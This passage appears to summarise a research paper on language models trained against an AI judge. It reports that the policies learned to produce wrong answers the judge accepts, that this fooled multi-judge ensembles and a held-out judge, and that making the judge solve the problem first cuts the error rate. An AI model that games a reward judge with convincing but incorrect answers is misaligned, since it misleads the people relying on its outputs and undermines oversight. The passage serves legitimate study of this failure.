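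After two rounds, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted 93.8 percent of its answers, up from 71.6 percent. The share of its answers that were correct stayed at about 20 percent. These are averages over three runs on 1,319 test problems, with the model instructed not to write out its reasoning. The Gemma model described earlier gave less consistent results. Its acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in three of five runs and did not increase in the other two.

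A control experiment rewarded the Qwen model for correct answers instead of answers the judge accepted. Accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed, so the judge's reward caused the problem, not DPO. The gap was also much smaller, 9 to 13 points, when the models wrote out their reasoning, because they got most problems right and the judge had few wrong answers to accept.

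Requiring several judges to agree didn't solve the problem. When training rewarded only answers that three judges from different model families all accepted, the share of wrong answers accepted by all three rose from 41 to 73 percent. The mistakes the policy learned also got past a fourth judge that wasn't used in training, which accepted 85 percent of the wrong answers, up from 56 percent.

The same could happen with a win-rate reward. If every answer in a group is wrong, one of them still beats the others, and it will probably be the most convincing. This pressure toward convincing answers continues as long as the judge can tell which wrong answer sounds better. A stored baseline answer doesn't prevent this, but if the baseline is correct, a reliable judge can check the other answers against it.

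The most effective remedy in the paper was to make the judge write its own solution before assessing the policy's answer. The judge then accepted 1.2 percent of wrong answers, compared with 71.9 percent when it was told to recompute the solution and reject the answer if uncertain. A related version, in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer, also worked as a training reward. In three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

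This remedy needs a judge that can solve the task and a final answer that a program can match. An essay has no single correct solution, so the judge can't check it this way. The paper suggests that a judge could instead commit to a list of criteria before reading the answer, but leaves this to future work. For open-ended tasks, a developer who trains a policy against its own answers still needs people to check the results.
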